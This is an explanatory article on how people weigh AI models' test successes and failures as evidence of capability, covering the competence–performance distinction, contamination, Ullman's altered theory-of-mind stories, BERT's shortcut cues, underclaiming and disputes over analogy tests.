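# Asymmetric weighing of AI successes and failures as evidence of capability

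## What passing or failing a test can show

Asymmetric weighing of AI successes and failures means treating one kind of test result as stronger evidence than the other about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Most of the debate concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which developers train on very large collections of text. Observers often take a model's failure on an easy question to reveal what the model really is, but attribute its success on a hard one to leaked test questions, memorization or luck. Other observers treat each success as a breakthrough and excuse each failure as a quirk of the test. Unequal weighing can be justified, since some results are stronger evidence than others, but people disagree about when.

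In January 2026 the statistician Andrew Gelman published *Retroactively Validated Hype*, a blog post that quotes the economist Gary Smith, a regular critic of claims about AI. Smith describes an experiment by Abhijit Mahabal with OpenAI's model o1. Mahabal proposed a variant of chess in which bishops and knights trade starting squares and each moves as the other does in ordinary chess. The changes cancel out, because a piece that moves like a knight still starts where knights always start, and only its name and shape are different. o1 missed this and wrote of "a fresh layer of complexity and mind-bending tactics". Mahabal then added a third change, suggested by Douglas Hofstadter, in which each of the two pieces is carved in the shape of the other. That restores ordinary chess completely, but o1 responded with 1,406 words that again treated the game as new. Smith concluded that language models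 are very bad at handling prompts even slightly different from their training text.

Gelman's readers tried the puzzle on other models. One reported that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, spotted the point immediately in its slower "thinking" mode. Another found that the default fast version of Google's Gemini 3 failed and the thinking version then corrected the mistake. The same reader cautioned that everyone in the discussion had found the puzzle on the internet, so the models might have found the answer there too. A third reader posted a long reply from the Chinese model DeepSeek that missed the point.

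This evidence is anecdotal. The readers reported single conversations, did not all use the same wording, and kept no count of results, so the discussion cannot settle what any of these models can do. It does show a pattern in how people interpreted the results. Smith took a failure as evidence about language models in general, while a reader responded to a pass by suggesting that the model might have read the answer. Each response is reasonable on its own, and they came from different people. But anyone who always applied both could never count a result in a model's favour.

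### Capability, performance and competence

A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, at a stated rate of success. The rate matters because people expect machine-learned programs to make occasional mistakes. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) therefore recommends using a failure rate to measure the degree to which a model has a capability, rather than declaring the model faulty after a single mistake. The conditions matter because success on one sort of question may not carry over to another. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a regularity in a model's behaviour across groups of similar questions. On that view, neither one answer nor a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method) amounts to a capability. "o1 cannot handle altered chess" and "GPT-5.2 can" are both incomplete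 as claims about capability because they omit the wording of the question and the number of attempts.

Performance is how well a system's behaviour met the standard of a test on a given occasion. Competence is the underlying capacity to meet that standard under good conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s to separate what speakers know of their language from what they actually say. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake, despite knowing how to conjugate "swim". *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) avoids the separate question of whether a language model knows anything in the human sense by defining competence as a computational capacity, and the definition above follows that one.

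An examiner can observe performance but has to infer competence, and either can occur without the other, so there are four possible cases. The cheating student and the anxious student in the table are Millière and Rathkopf's examples, and the column on addition extends another of theirs.

| Result | Competence | A student | A language model doing addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Present | Knows the material and answers correctly | Applies a general method to a sum absent from its training data |
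| Pass | Absent | Cheats | Finds the sum in a stored table of answers |
| Fail | Absent | Never learned the material | Has only the stored table, which lacks this sum |
| Fail | Present | Knows the material but panics | Has a general method but runs out of permitted output before the end |

An examiner cannot tell from a single result which case it is. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that success on a single test does not establish a capacity, and failure does not prove its absence.

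Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty with animals and infants, who cannot explain their answers. In her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hooves. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans could not answer when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans was relying on facial cues that told him when to stop tapping, so his correct answers were not evidence that he could do arithmetic.

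Infants, by contrast, can seem to lack knowledge that they have. They drop their toys as if they had no idea what gravity will do. Yet when experimenters show them an object that seems to float in the air, they stare at it longer than at one that rests on a surface. Firestone concludes that the infants knew that unsupported objects fall, and that poor motor control had hidden this knowledge.

Sometimes, though, a failure does reflect a missing competence. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts may be unsuited to English sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. Because signing does not require speech sounds, Firestone treats this failure as much better evidence of a missing competence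 than the failure to speak. In the cases of Hans, the infants and Nim, researchers needed a further experiment to interpret the first result.

Nobody ran such an experiment on o1, but Gelman suggested one. He compared the chess replies to what a well-read person might say without paying attention, and said he did not know whether the model would do better if told to focus on the question.

### Rival explanations of a pass and of a failure

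The most common rival explanation of a pass is contamination, which means that test questions or answers, exact or reworded, were in the model's training data. For example, a developer might collect training text from a web forum where someone had discussed an exam question. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that even after exact copies are deleted, paraphrases, fragments of solutions and records of discussions can remain and lead a model to the right answer. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses "soft contamination" to mean training on items that match a test question in content but not in wording, which standard filters miss.

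Memorization is producing an answer by recalling stored text instead of working it out. A model that recites the well-known solution to a riddle after someone has changed the riddle has probably memorized it. Memorization is different from contamination, which means that the test question was in the training data, though people often confuse the two. A model that saw a question in training may still be able to work out the answer. The reader who cautioned Gelman's other readers suggested that a model might have seen the chess puzzle in training or looked up the answer during the conversation. Only the first would be contamination, and nobody in the discussion showed that either had happened.

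Shallow generalization falls between recall and general competence. A model that generalizes shallowly succeeds only on problems close in form or meaning to those in its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues apply the term when training on reworded test questions improves a model's results on unseen questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. A student who drills one exam board's past papers might likewise improve on that board's exams but not on another's.

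Evaluators have two main ways of testing these explanations. One is to alter a known test problem in ways that should not matter to a solver who understands it. Mahabal's chess variant is an informal example. The other is to use a fresh test, which its makers wrote or published after the model's training data was collected, or kept private. ARC, a set of visual puzzles by the researcher François Chollet, is partly private. According to Mitchell, Chollet designed 1,000 puzzles, published 800 and held back 200. Keeping a test private guards against copies of its questions in the training data, but it gives less protection against shallow generalization, because the published puzzles remain available for practice.

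A failure can also be explained by an auxiliary factor, which is something outside the tested competence, such as an output limit or an unclear prompt. Smith's second experiment may contain one. He told a model about tic-tac-toe on a grid turned 90 degrees to the right, and the model discussed the turn as if it might affect play. When one of Gelman's readers asked Gemini 3 Pro the same question, its reply distinguished turning the grid once before the game, which changes nothing, from turning it after every move, which changes a great deal. Smith's wording had not ruled out the second reading. But an auxiliary factor excuses only the errors it can explain. Smith's model also recommended turning the grid to the left to challenge expert players. The ambiguity does not account for that advice, because left and right turns give mirror-image games on either reading.

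Altered problems can also show how little a single result can establish. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered questions about chains of objects, each in front of or behind another. Every question came in two equivalent versions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got both versions right in 97.0% of pairs on chains of length 4, but in only 56.8% on the longest chains, of length 1,024. In another 32.7% of pairs at that length, it got exactly one version right, so an examiner who used only one version would have recorded a pass or a failure depending on which version came up. The model's average accuracy at that length, 73.1%, does not show how often its results differed between versions. A fair description of GPT-4.1's capability on this task has to give the chain length and the success rate, rather than say only that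 it can or cannot do the task.

### The asymmetry and its mirror image

Psychologists who study people use the distinction between competence and performance to ask both whether someone who passed a test might lack the competence and whether someone who failed might have it. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models apply the distinction "almost exclusively" to good performance. These researchers check whether a model that passed was, in effect, cheating, but they seldom check whether a model that failed has the competence and was hindered by something else, as an anxious student might be.

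The asymmetry lies in the questions an evaluator asks about a result, not in the verdict. An evaluator who looks for rival explanations of both the pass and the failure may still have reason to give the failure more weight, because how much a result should count depends on how probable it was with the competence and without it. Millière and Rathkopf allow for this, since they regard the habit of questioning just one kind of result as a sign of bias only when it lacks adequate justification. They suspect the habit grew out of a reasonable wish to restrain anthropomorphism, the tendency to credit machines with human qualities on thin evidence.

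Firestone wrote in 2020 that the scientific literature comparing humans with machines almost never distinguished performance from competence. According to Firestone, critics of accuracy benchmarks had made familiar the idea that humans and machines may perform alike for different reasons, but it was less familiar that they may perform differently despite similar competence. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, drew a comparison with animal psychology, which had worked hard to avoid the false positives that come from reading human abilities into animals. More recently, the field had also confronted the false negatives that come from measuring animals against a human standard. Buckner found that AI researchers had so far given very little critical attention to the human side of their own comparisons.

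Millière and Rathkopf, whose article appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, give no count of studies to support their observation, so it is best read as informed testimony about a tendency. They discuss some of the exceptions, such as experiments in which models did much better once researchers gave them the kind of preparation that human subjects had received. Mitchell warns against misreading results in either direction, as do van Duijn and colleagues in their textbook.

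The opposite habit is to take passes at face value and excuse failures. Mitchell, who has often published negative results about AI, says that companies test a system on a narrow benchmark and then make broad claims about "reasoning" or "understanding". She quotes a group of scholars who object to concluding, from success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, that a system has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning. Their objection to drawing that conclusion from one test holds however good AI systems have since become at mathematics. She also says that researchers who report failures hear that their results are not worth publishing because AI is improving so fast. In the discussion on Gelman's blog, one commenter dismissed the chess and tic-tac-toe questions as "silly" and unlike anything real users do. Another compared a model that answers without understanding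 to a student who hands in copied homework.

The appeal to fast improvement has some force, and Gelman's title refers to it. A company claims that its model can do something it can't, a newer model can do it a year later, and the hype then looks justified. But the original claim was still false when the company made it. Similarly, o1's replies about chess are evidence about o1 however GPT-5.2 answers the same question, and by themselves they are weak evidence about GPT-5.2.

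## The case for giving failures more weight

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, did about as well as nine-year-old children on standard tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe and want. He argued that either the tests are valid and language models now have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists have to rethink tests they have long used on children. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, rejected both options and argued more generally that failures should count for more than successes.

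### Ullman's argument

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks that when someone claims a language model has developed theory of mind, the examiner should presume strongly that it has not, instead of treating the two possibilities as equally likely. His reason is that people see faces in clouds and have attributed mental states to the wind, so they are likely to read too much into fluent text as well. He also argues that a system with the ability should cope with small changes that leave the principle of a problem intact. If such a change makes the system fail, he thinks the failure should outweigh the system's average score.

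Ullman defends the third premise with an example about arithmetic. Suppose someone claims that a machine has learned to multiply, while others suspect that it has memorized questions and answers. The machine gets 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score would be above 99%. Ullman thinks this average is misleading, because a general method of multiplying would also work on larger numbers, and the failure suggests that the machine doesn't have one.

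The example works because a machine could answer all 100 pairings of the digits 0 to 9 correctly with either a memorized times table or a general method, so a harder question is needed to distinguish the two. A correct answer to 213 × 261 would also have been stronger evidence than another dozen correct easy answers, so the example supports giving more weight to revealing questions, whether the machine gets them right or wrong. The failure counts for so much partly because the claim "It has learned to multiply" covers all numbers, and one clear exception weakens such a claim more than one further success supports it. The failure doesn't weaken the more modest claim that the machine can multiply single digits.

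The argument also omits a premise, which is that the machine had whatever it needed to carry out the method. Only then does the failure point to a missing method. Most people who know how to multiply would fail 213 × 261 in their heads but would get 55,593 with pencil and paper. Ullman's experiment meets this condition better than his multiplication example does, because it uses stories of a few sentences that require no long working.

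The presumption needs separate scrutiny, because an examiner can accept it without giving failures extra weight, and vice versa. A tendency to see minds everywhere is a good reason to distrust one's first impression of a conversation with a chatbot, but a weaker reason to distrust a scored test with proper controls, because the score does not depend on how lifelike the model seems.

### The popcorn bag and the moved cat

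Kosinski had adapted two classic tests for children. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves it to a box. To pass, a child or model has to say what the character falsely believes. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so Kosinski could measure the probability GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" after the words "She believes that the bag is full of". Ullman used the same procedure on altered stories.

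| Story | What Sam, John or Mark should believe | GPT-3.5's preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn in a bag labelled "chocolate" (original) | Chocolate | Chocolate, 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate, 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Nothing on the strength of the label | Chocolate, 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that it holds popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate, 87% |
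| John's cat, moved from basket to box (original) | Basket | Basket, 98% |
| The containers are transparent (the basket is now a glass chest) | Box | Chest, 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | Box | Basket, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | Box | Basket, 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket, 99% |

The last row is the most revealing, because working out what Mark believes is no harder than working out what John believes, and Mark put the cat in the box himself. Ullman suggests that the model may have learned from the many versions of this test in its training text that the character looks where the object isn't, and then applied that pattern to the wrong man.

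These results are from 2023 and cover a single model, so they don't show how later models handle altered belief stories. They are also limited evidence about GPT-3.5. Ullman did not give the altered stories to people. The story with transparent containers still ended by saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which might steer some human readers towards the chest, though Ullman says the errors persisted when he added that John looked carefully around the room. Ullman also says he did not mean to list every case he had tried, so the eight altered stories show that GPT-3.5 could fail in these ways but don't give a failure rate.

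Ullman also had to publish a correction. He had tried a second ending after each popcorn story, "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating". An early version of his paper reported that the model got this ending wrong too when the bag was transparent. As far as he could later tell, an accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag" caused the wrong answer. With the double space, the model's top answer was "chocolate", at 53%. With a single space, it was "popcorn", at 58%, compared with 14% for "popcorn" in Kosinski's original story.

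The correction can support either side. No one who understood the story would change their answer because of a stray space, so the slip is further evidence that the model's answers were fragile. But the model gave a sensible answer on the corrected text, so one of the failures first reported came from a typing error unrelated to theory of mind, and an examiner who gave that failure heavy weight would have been misled.

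### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Suspicion of successes is much older than language models. Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, convinced most of the experts who saw him before Pfungst's experiments. *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell's June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, gives a modern example. In 2018 researchers described a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers were common in photographs of malignant lesions but not of benign ones.

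The most thorough case concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a test in which each question gives a claim, such as "Google is not a harmful monopoly", and a reason, such as "People can choose not to use Google". The model has to choose which of two assumptions connects the reason to the claim: other search engines don't redirect to Google, or all of them do. BERT's best run scored 77%, compared with 50% for guessing and an average of 80% for people without training in the task.

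Niven and Kao found that the wording of the options hinted at the correct answers. The most useful clue was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two options in 64% of the questions. That option was correct 61% of the time. They then trained BERT on the options alone, without the claim or the reason. With no argument to understand, its best run still scored 71%. Finally, they added a copy of each question with the opposite claim and the other option as the correct answer, so that every clue pointed equally often to right and wrong answers. BERT's best score dropped to 53%, and they concluded that it had learned nothing about argument comprehension.

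That conclusion is sound for BERT as trained on this task, with 1,210 examples in which the clues worked. It leaves open what the same model might have learned from examples without those clues, and Niven and Kao call BERT a very strong learner. Their evidence is much better than a failure alone would be. The 71% score shows how BERT could get so many answers right without understanding any argument, and the mirrored test shows how it does when the clues no longer help. Pfungst had done the same for Hans by identifying the facial cues and then removing them. Ullman's explanation of the cat story, by contrast, is a plausible guess that he did not test directly.

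More recent models can also reach correct answers by unintended routes. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell describes how her group tested OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models on simplified ARC puzzles. The solver sees examples of coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Her group asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the models' grids were correct, the rules they stated were the intended ones about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. One of o3's rules did not fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid. The stated rules nearly always matched the models' grids. Mitchell takes this as evidence that the models had used those rules, although a model might also make up a rule afterwards to suit its grid.

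Psychologists treat evidence about people with this much suspicion too, at least when they study infants. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a puppet try to climb a hill while a second puppet helped it up and a third pushed it down. The infants then reached for the helper, which suggested an early preference for kindness. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top, and found that infants chose whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The original team disputed this in 2015, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell retells the story because such persistence is rare in AI research.

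These cases justify checking successes for shortcuts. Presuming that a shortcut exists would also require knowing how often impressive results have survived such checks, which can't be worked out from a list of exposed failures.

### Uneven abilities

Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review gives a broader reason for caution. She describes current AI as having "jagged intelligence" because it excels at some problems and fails at others that seem similar. Her examples include GPT-4's programming scores, which fell on newer problems, and school mathematics questions that models got wrong once researchers at Apple added irrelevant details. In people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, and human exams rely on this. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can probably handle many legal questions that the exam left out. Exams also rely on candidates not having memorized large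 parts of the internet. She argues that neither assumption need hold for a language model, so passing an exam is weaker evidence of a model's ability than of a person's.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more formal version of this argument. A few well-chosen questions can test whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in familiar ways that the questions are designed to detect. A model that misunderstands in ways no person does could answer every question correctly and still not understand the concept. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend, and reports high rates of it in tests on literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases.

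Both arguments weaken the inference from a pass to general ability, but they also weaken the inference from a failure to general inability, which their supporters mention less often. If success on hard problems does not predict success on easy ones, then failure on an easy problem does not predict failure on hard ones. A teacher can infer from a pupil's mistake in simple addition that calculus is out of reach, but only because human skills build on each other in a familiar order. Jaggedness is therefore a reason to make narrower claims about both ability and inability. It gives failures more weight only where someone has claimed that a system's ability is general.

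For some abilities, generality is part of the ability itself. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that having certain abilities entails having related ones. Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". In their view, a system of symbols explains this because it builds both sentences from the same parts, while nothing about a neural network guarantees that it will handle the second sentence if it handles the first. On this view, if a system handles one sentence but fails on the other, the failure shows that its success did not come from the ability that people have.

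In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented a neural network in *Nature* as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) defend the argument in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. The network learns small invented languages in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them, such as repeating a disc three times. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 new test phrases by Lake and Baroni's procedure and tried each with every pairing of words and colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. It often failed on a phrase that differed by only one disc's colour from a phrase it had mastered. It could learn words for repeating a disc two to eight times, the range in its training, but not words for repeating it once or nine times.

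Goodale and Mascarenhas report results for all 100 phrases, so these failures cannot be a handful picked from many successes. However, their conclusion covers current neural networks in general, while they tested only one small network built for this task. For large language models, they cite only a score of 58% that Lake and Baroni had reported for GPT-4, a model from 2023. They also did not test people on the new phrases, though they strongly suspect that people would do better.

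### Announced successes and unreported failures

Another reason to discount successes is that companies and enthusiasts choose what to announce. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao writes of the evidence on AI and research mathematics that "successes are announced and failures are not". He adds that announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help and how much of the solution was already in the literature. A few months earlier, he told Quanta Magazine that the models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026).

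When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026, it said each had cost under $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Where people have kept count, failures have been common. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports on a database of attempts at the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, in which AI tools of that generation, since overtaken, succeeded one or two percent of the time.

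Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator" and set out to supply the denominator. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that he thought especially interesting and difficult. Five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt, and a computer program checked every proof. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four models settled none. The same model reached a total of five after further attempts with larger budgets.

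The count confirms Tao's complaint that most attempts fail, but it also confirms the ability claimed in the announcements. An open problem has no published solution for a model to recite, and a proof that passes the checker is correct no matter how many other attempts failed. The success rate was much higher on easier research problems. Tao cites the First Proof project, whose second round used ten problems that mathematicians had solved but never posted online. Expert referees passed at least one AI solution to seven of them. The count for the 68 conjectures was also soon out of date. According to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of them had been solved by 29 October 2026, many in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

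Unreported failures therefore hide how reliable and how expensive an ability is. They cast doubt on the success itself only where luck could have produced it. BERT's 77% is a small example, because it was the best of 20 runs, and the median run scored 71%. Selective reporting can distort the record of failures too. Readers of Ullman's eight altered stories don't know how many alterations were tried, just as readers of OpenAI's ten theorems don't know how many problems were attempted.

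### What could count as evidence of competence

Ullman expected later models to pass his altered stories, but he argued that passing would not necessarily show that they could reason about beliefs. He declined to publish a program for generating more variations because developers could train a model on its output. The model might then cover the range of likely stories so densely that it rarely failed, without reasoning about beliefs. He also argued that people judge minds by how behaviour comes about as well as by the behaviour itself. It would be rude to ignore a person who says "have a nice day", but not to ignore a recording of the same words set off by a motion detector. He therefore answers Kosinski's dilemma by holding that a test can be valid for children and still leave us doubtful about a machine that passes it, because we have reason to think children work differently.

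The danger is that no result could then count in a machine's favour. Evidence about a system's inner workings should still be able to change Ullman's verdict, because he believes that machines could in principle have any human mental ability and points to existing programs that explicitly model other people's goals and beliefs. Goodale and Mascarenhas also ask for more than behaviour. Even if a network never made a mistake, they would want an explanation of why its abilities come in groups.

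*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this kind. The researchers studied how a language model processes simple stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without the other's knowledge. By tracing cause and effect inside the model, they found a recurring mechanism, which they call a lookback, that retrieves earlier information when a question makes it relevant. When one character can see what another does, a further lookback retrieves information about the observed character and updates the observer's beliefs. This mechanism is very different from playing a recorded message. However, the finding covers only one kind of simple story, and the researchers call it a step towards working out how models reason about minds.

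Ullman does not say how closely a machine's method would have to resemble a person's. His arithmetic example suggests a modest standard, because it concerns only whether the machine has a general method or a stock of answers. Behaviour alone can come close to settling that. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many to store, so a machine that reliably multiplied random pairs would have to be computing the answers. Someone who accepts that test for multiplication, but would reject a test made of new belief stories however many there were, has to explain what the stories leave untested.

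## The case against reading failures as lack of ability

By 2021, several celebrated results in natural language processing had not held up under closer testing, including BERT's score on the argument test. Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that the field had overcorrected. He used "underclaiming" for statements that make current systems sound less capable than they are, often by citing the failures of older ones. He thought hype was also a problem, probably worst in company publicity and the press. But reviewers already challenged exaggerated successes, and he wanted them to challenge exaggerated failures too.

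### Failures that had gone out of date

Bowman's main example is SQuAD, a test in which a system reads a passage and answers questions about it. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang published a simple way of adding text to the passages that fooled many leading systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 and 69. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", and Bowman found similar statements elsewhere. XLNet still lost 20 points when the text was added, so the weakness remained, but the 2017 figures were out of date.

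To measure such delays, Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model newer than summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, released in 2018. The median gap between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years. The sample was small, and a similar check of a conference later that year gave a gap of two years. Bowman accepts that careful analysis takes time, but the choice of model could decide the result. On one test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could study with much the same tools, got 96% right. Readers of the literature would have seen the newest models' successes alongside older models' failures, and might have doubted the successes as a result.

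Bowman also objected to the way researchers read scores on adversarial tests. People build these tests by writing questions for a model to answer and keeping the ones it gets wrong. A model that answers 99.9% of ordinary questions correctly would still score zero on a test made only of its mistakes, and similar models would probably do badly too. The same method could produce a test on which a careful person scores zero, because people disagree about many questions of judgement. Such a test can show what kinds of mistakes a model makes, but the score can't measure how capable the model is. The same caution applies to collections of chatbot blunders that people post online.

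Bowman argues that underclaiming does practical harm. Suppose a company uses a biased model to screen job applications and finds it useful. If researchers say the model understands nothing, managers who see it working have little reason to trust them and may ignore an accurate warning about bias. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems, because planners need to know how capable the present ones are.

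He therefore asked anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. He deliberately proposed no matching rule for successes. Developers try to preserve successes and fix failures in the next generation of models, so he expected reports of failure to go out of date sooner than reports of success. This is a good reason to discount an old failure as evidence about a new model, but it doesn't apply when the best current model fails.

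### Three ways a capable system can fail

Millière and Rathkopf address that harder case. They call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a failed test always means a missing competence. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make this assumption false.

A model may fail a test because the task demands something besides the ability being tested. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can distinguish "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". The tester could number the two sentences and ask the model which is better, or measure the probability the model assigns to each and check whether the grammatical one scores higher. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared these methods and found that measuring probabilities often gave better results. The explicit question also requires the model to judge sentences on request, and a model can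 be poor at that even if it assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences.

A model can also run out of computation before it reaches the answer. A standard language model does a limited amount of processing for each piece of text it produces, so it does less when it must answer at once than when it can first write out its working. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as often as the user chooses without writing anything down. In one question, someone making mini lamps by putting glow sticks in jars has to buy larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what that was. After a few rounds of processing it preferred "jars", but after more rounds the same model preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks".

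Interference between mechanisms is harder to detect from outside. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network first memorized the sums in its training data. It then developed a general method, but the memorized answers kept spoiling its results on new sums until further training removed them. For a while, then, the network did badly on the test even though it contained a method that would have worked.

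Linguists set aside slips of memory and attention when they describe a speaker's competence. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) sees a closer parallel to these slips in competing mechanisms inside a model than in a badly matched test, which he notes is not directly equivalent. The difference matters in practice because a tester can fix an unfair test, whereas interference between mechanisms is part of the model and affects everyone who uses it.

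### When an excuse is legitimate

With a little ingenuity, anyone can blame any failure on an auxiliary factor, such as a confusing prompt, a question that looked like a joke, or too little time. If such explanations needed no evidence, no failure could count against a model. Likewise, no success could count in a model's favor if people could dismiss it just by suggesting that the answers might have leaked into the training data.

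*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) holds that a failure supports the conclusion that an ability is missing only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having the ability. A reasonable test of an explanation that is compatible with the ability is whether it names a specific factor that someone can remove, and whether performance recovers when they do. Until someone has tried removing the factor, the explanation is only a hypothesis.

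Removing an obstacle must not supply the ability being tested. A calculator is fair help in a physics exam but not in an arithmetic exam, and a hint that gives away the answer is fair in neither. If the model then succeeds, its earlier failure still shows how it performs under the original conditions. Someone who gives a model little thinking time, for example, won't get the performance it reaches with more.

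Many language models, for example, used to miscount the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues explain that software converts text into chunks before a model processes it, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters. They compare this to a limit on perception. A tester could remove this limit by writing the word with spaces between the letters. The excuse would hold if the model then counted correctly, but if it still miscounted, something else would have to be wrong.

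Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old". But, as Millière and Rathkopf recount, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no introduction to the task. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts to make the conditions more alike, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples may have taught the models the rule, but the training could have taught the people something too, and a few examples would be very little to learn nested grammar from.

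### The dispute over letter-string analogies

A longer dispute shows how hard it can be to remove one factor at a time. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of the analogy problems they tried. In one type, the solver sees "a b c d" become "a b c e" and has to change "i j k l" in the same way, to "i j k m". Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on familiarity with the alphabet, so they tried problems with the alphabet in a new order. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) had called altered problems of this sort, such as arithmetic in base 9, "counterfactual tasks". Models in that study beat chance on most of them, but by less than their scores on the ordinary versions would suggest.

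In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and three GPT models analogy problems that used the ordinary alphabet, alphabets with up to 20 letters moved, and invented alphabets of symbols. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of the simplest problems, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the unfamiliar ones, especially those made of symbols.

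Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, had already answered an earlier round of such results. They argued that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up each letter's position, and its accuracy rose to about the human level. They got nearly the same result with a new shuffled alphabet, which they tested in case GPT-4 had seen the first one in training. GPT-4's errors support their explanation particularly well. Of ten problems that required extending a sequence by skipping a letter, it solved only the one where it used code to measure the skip.

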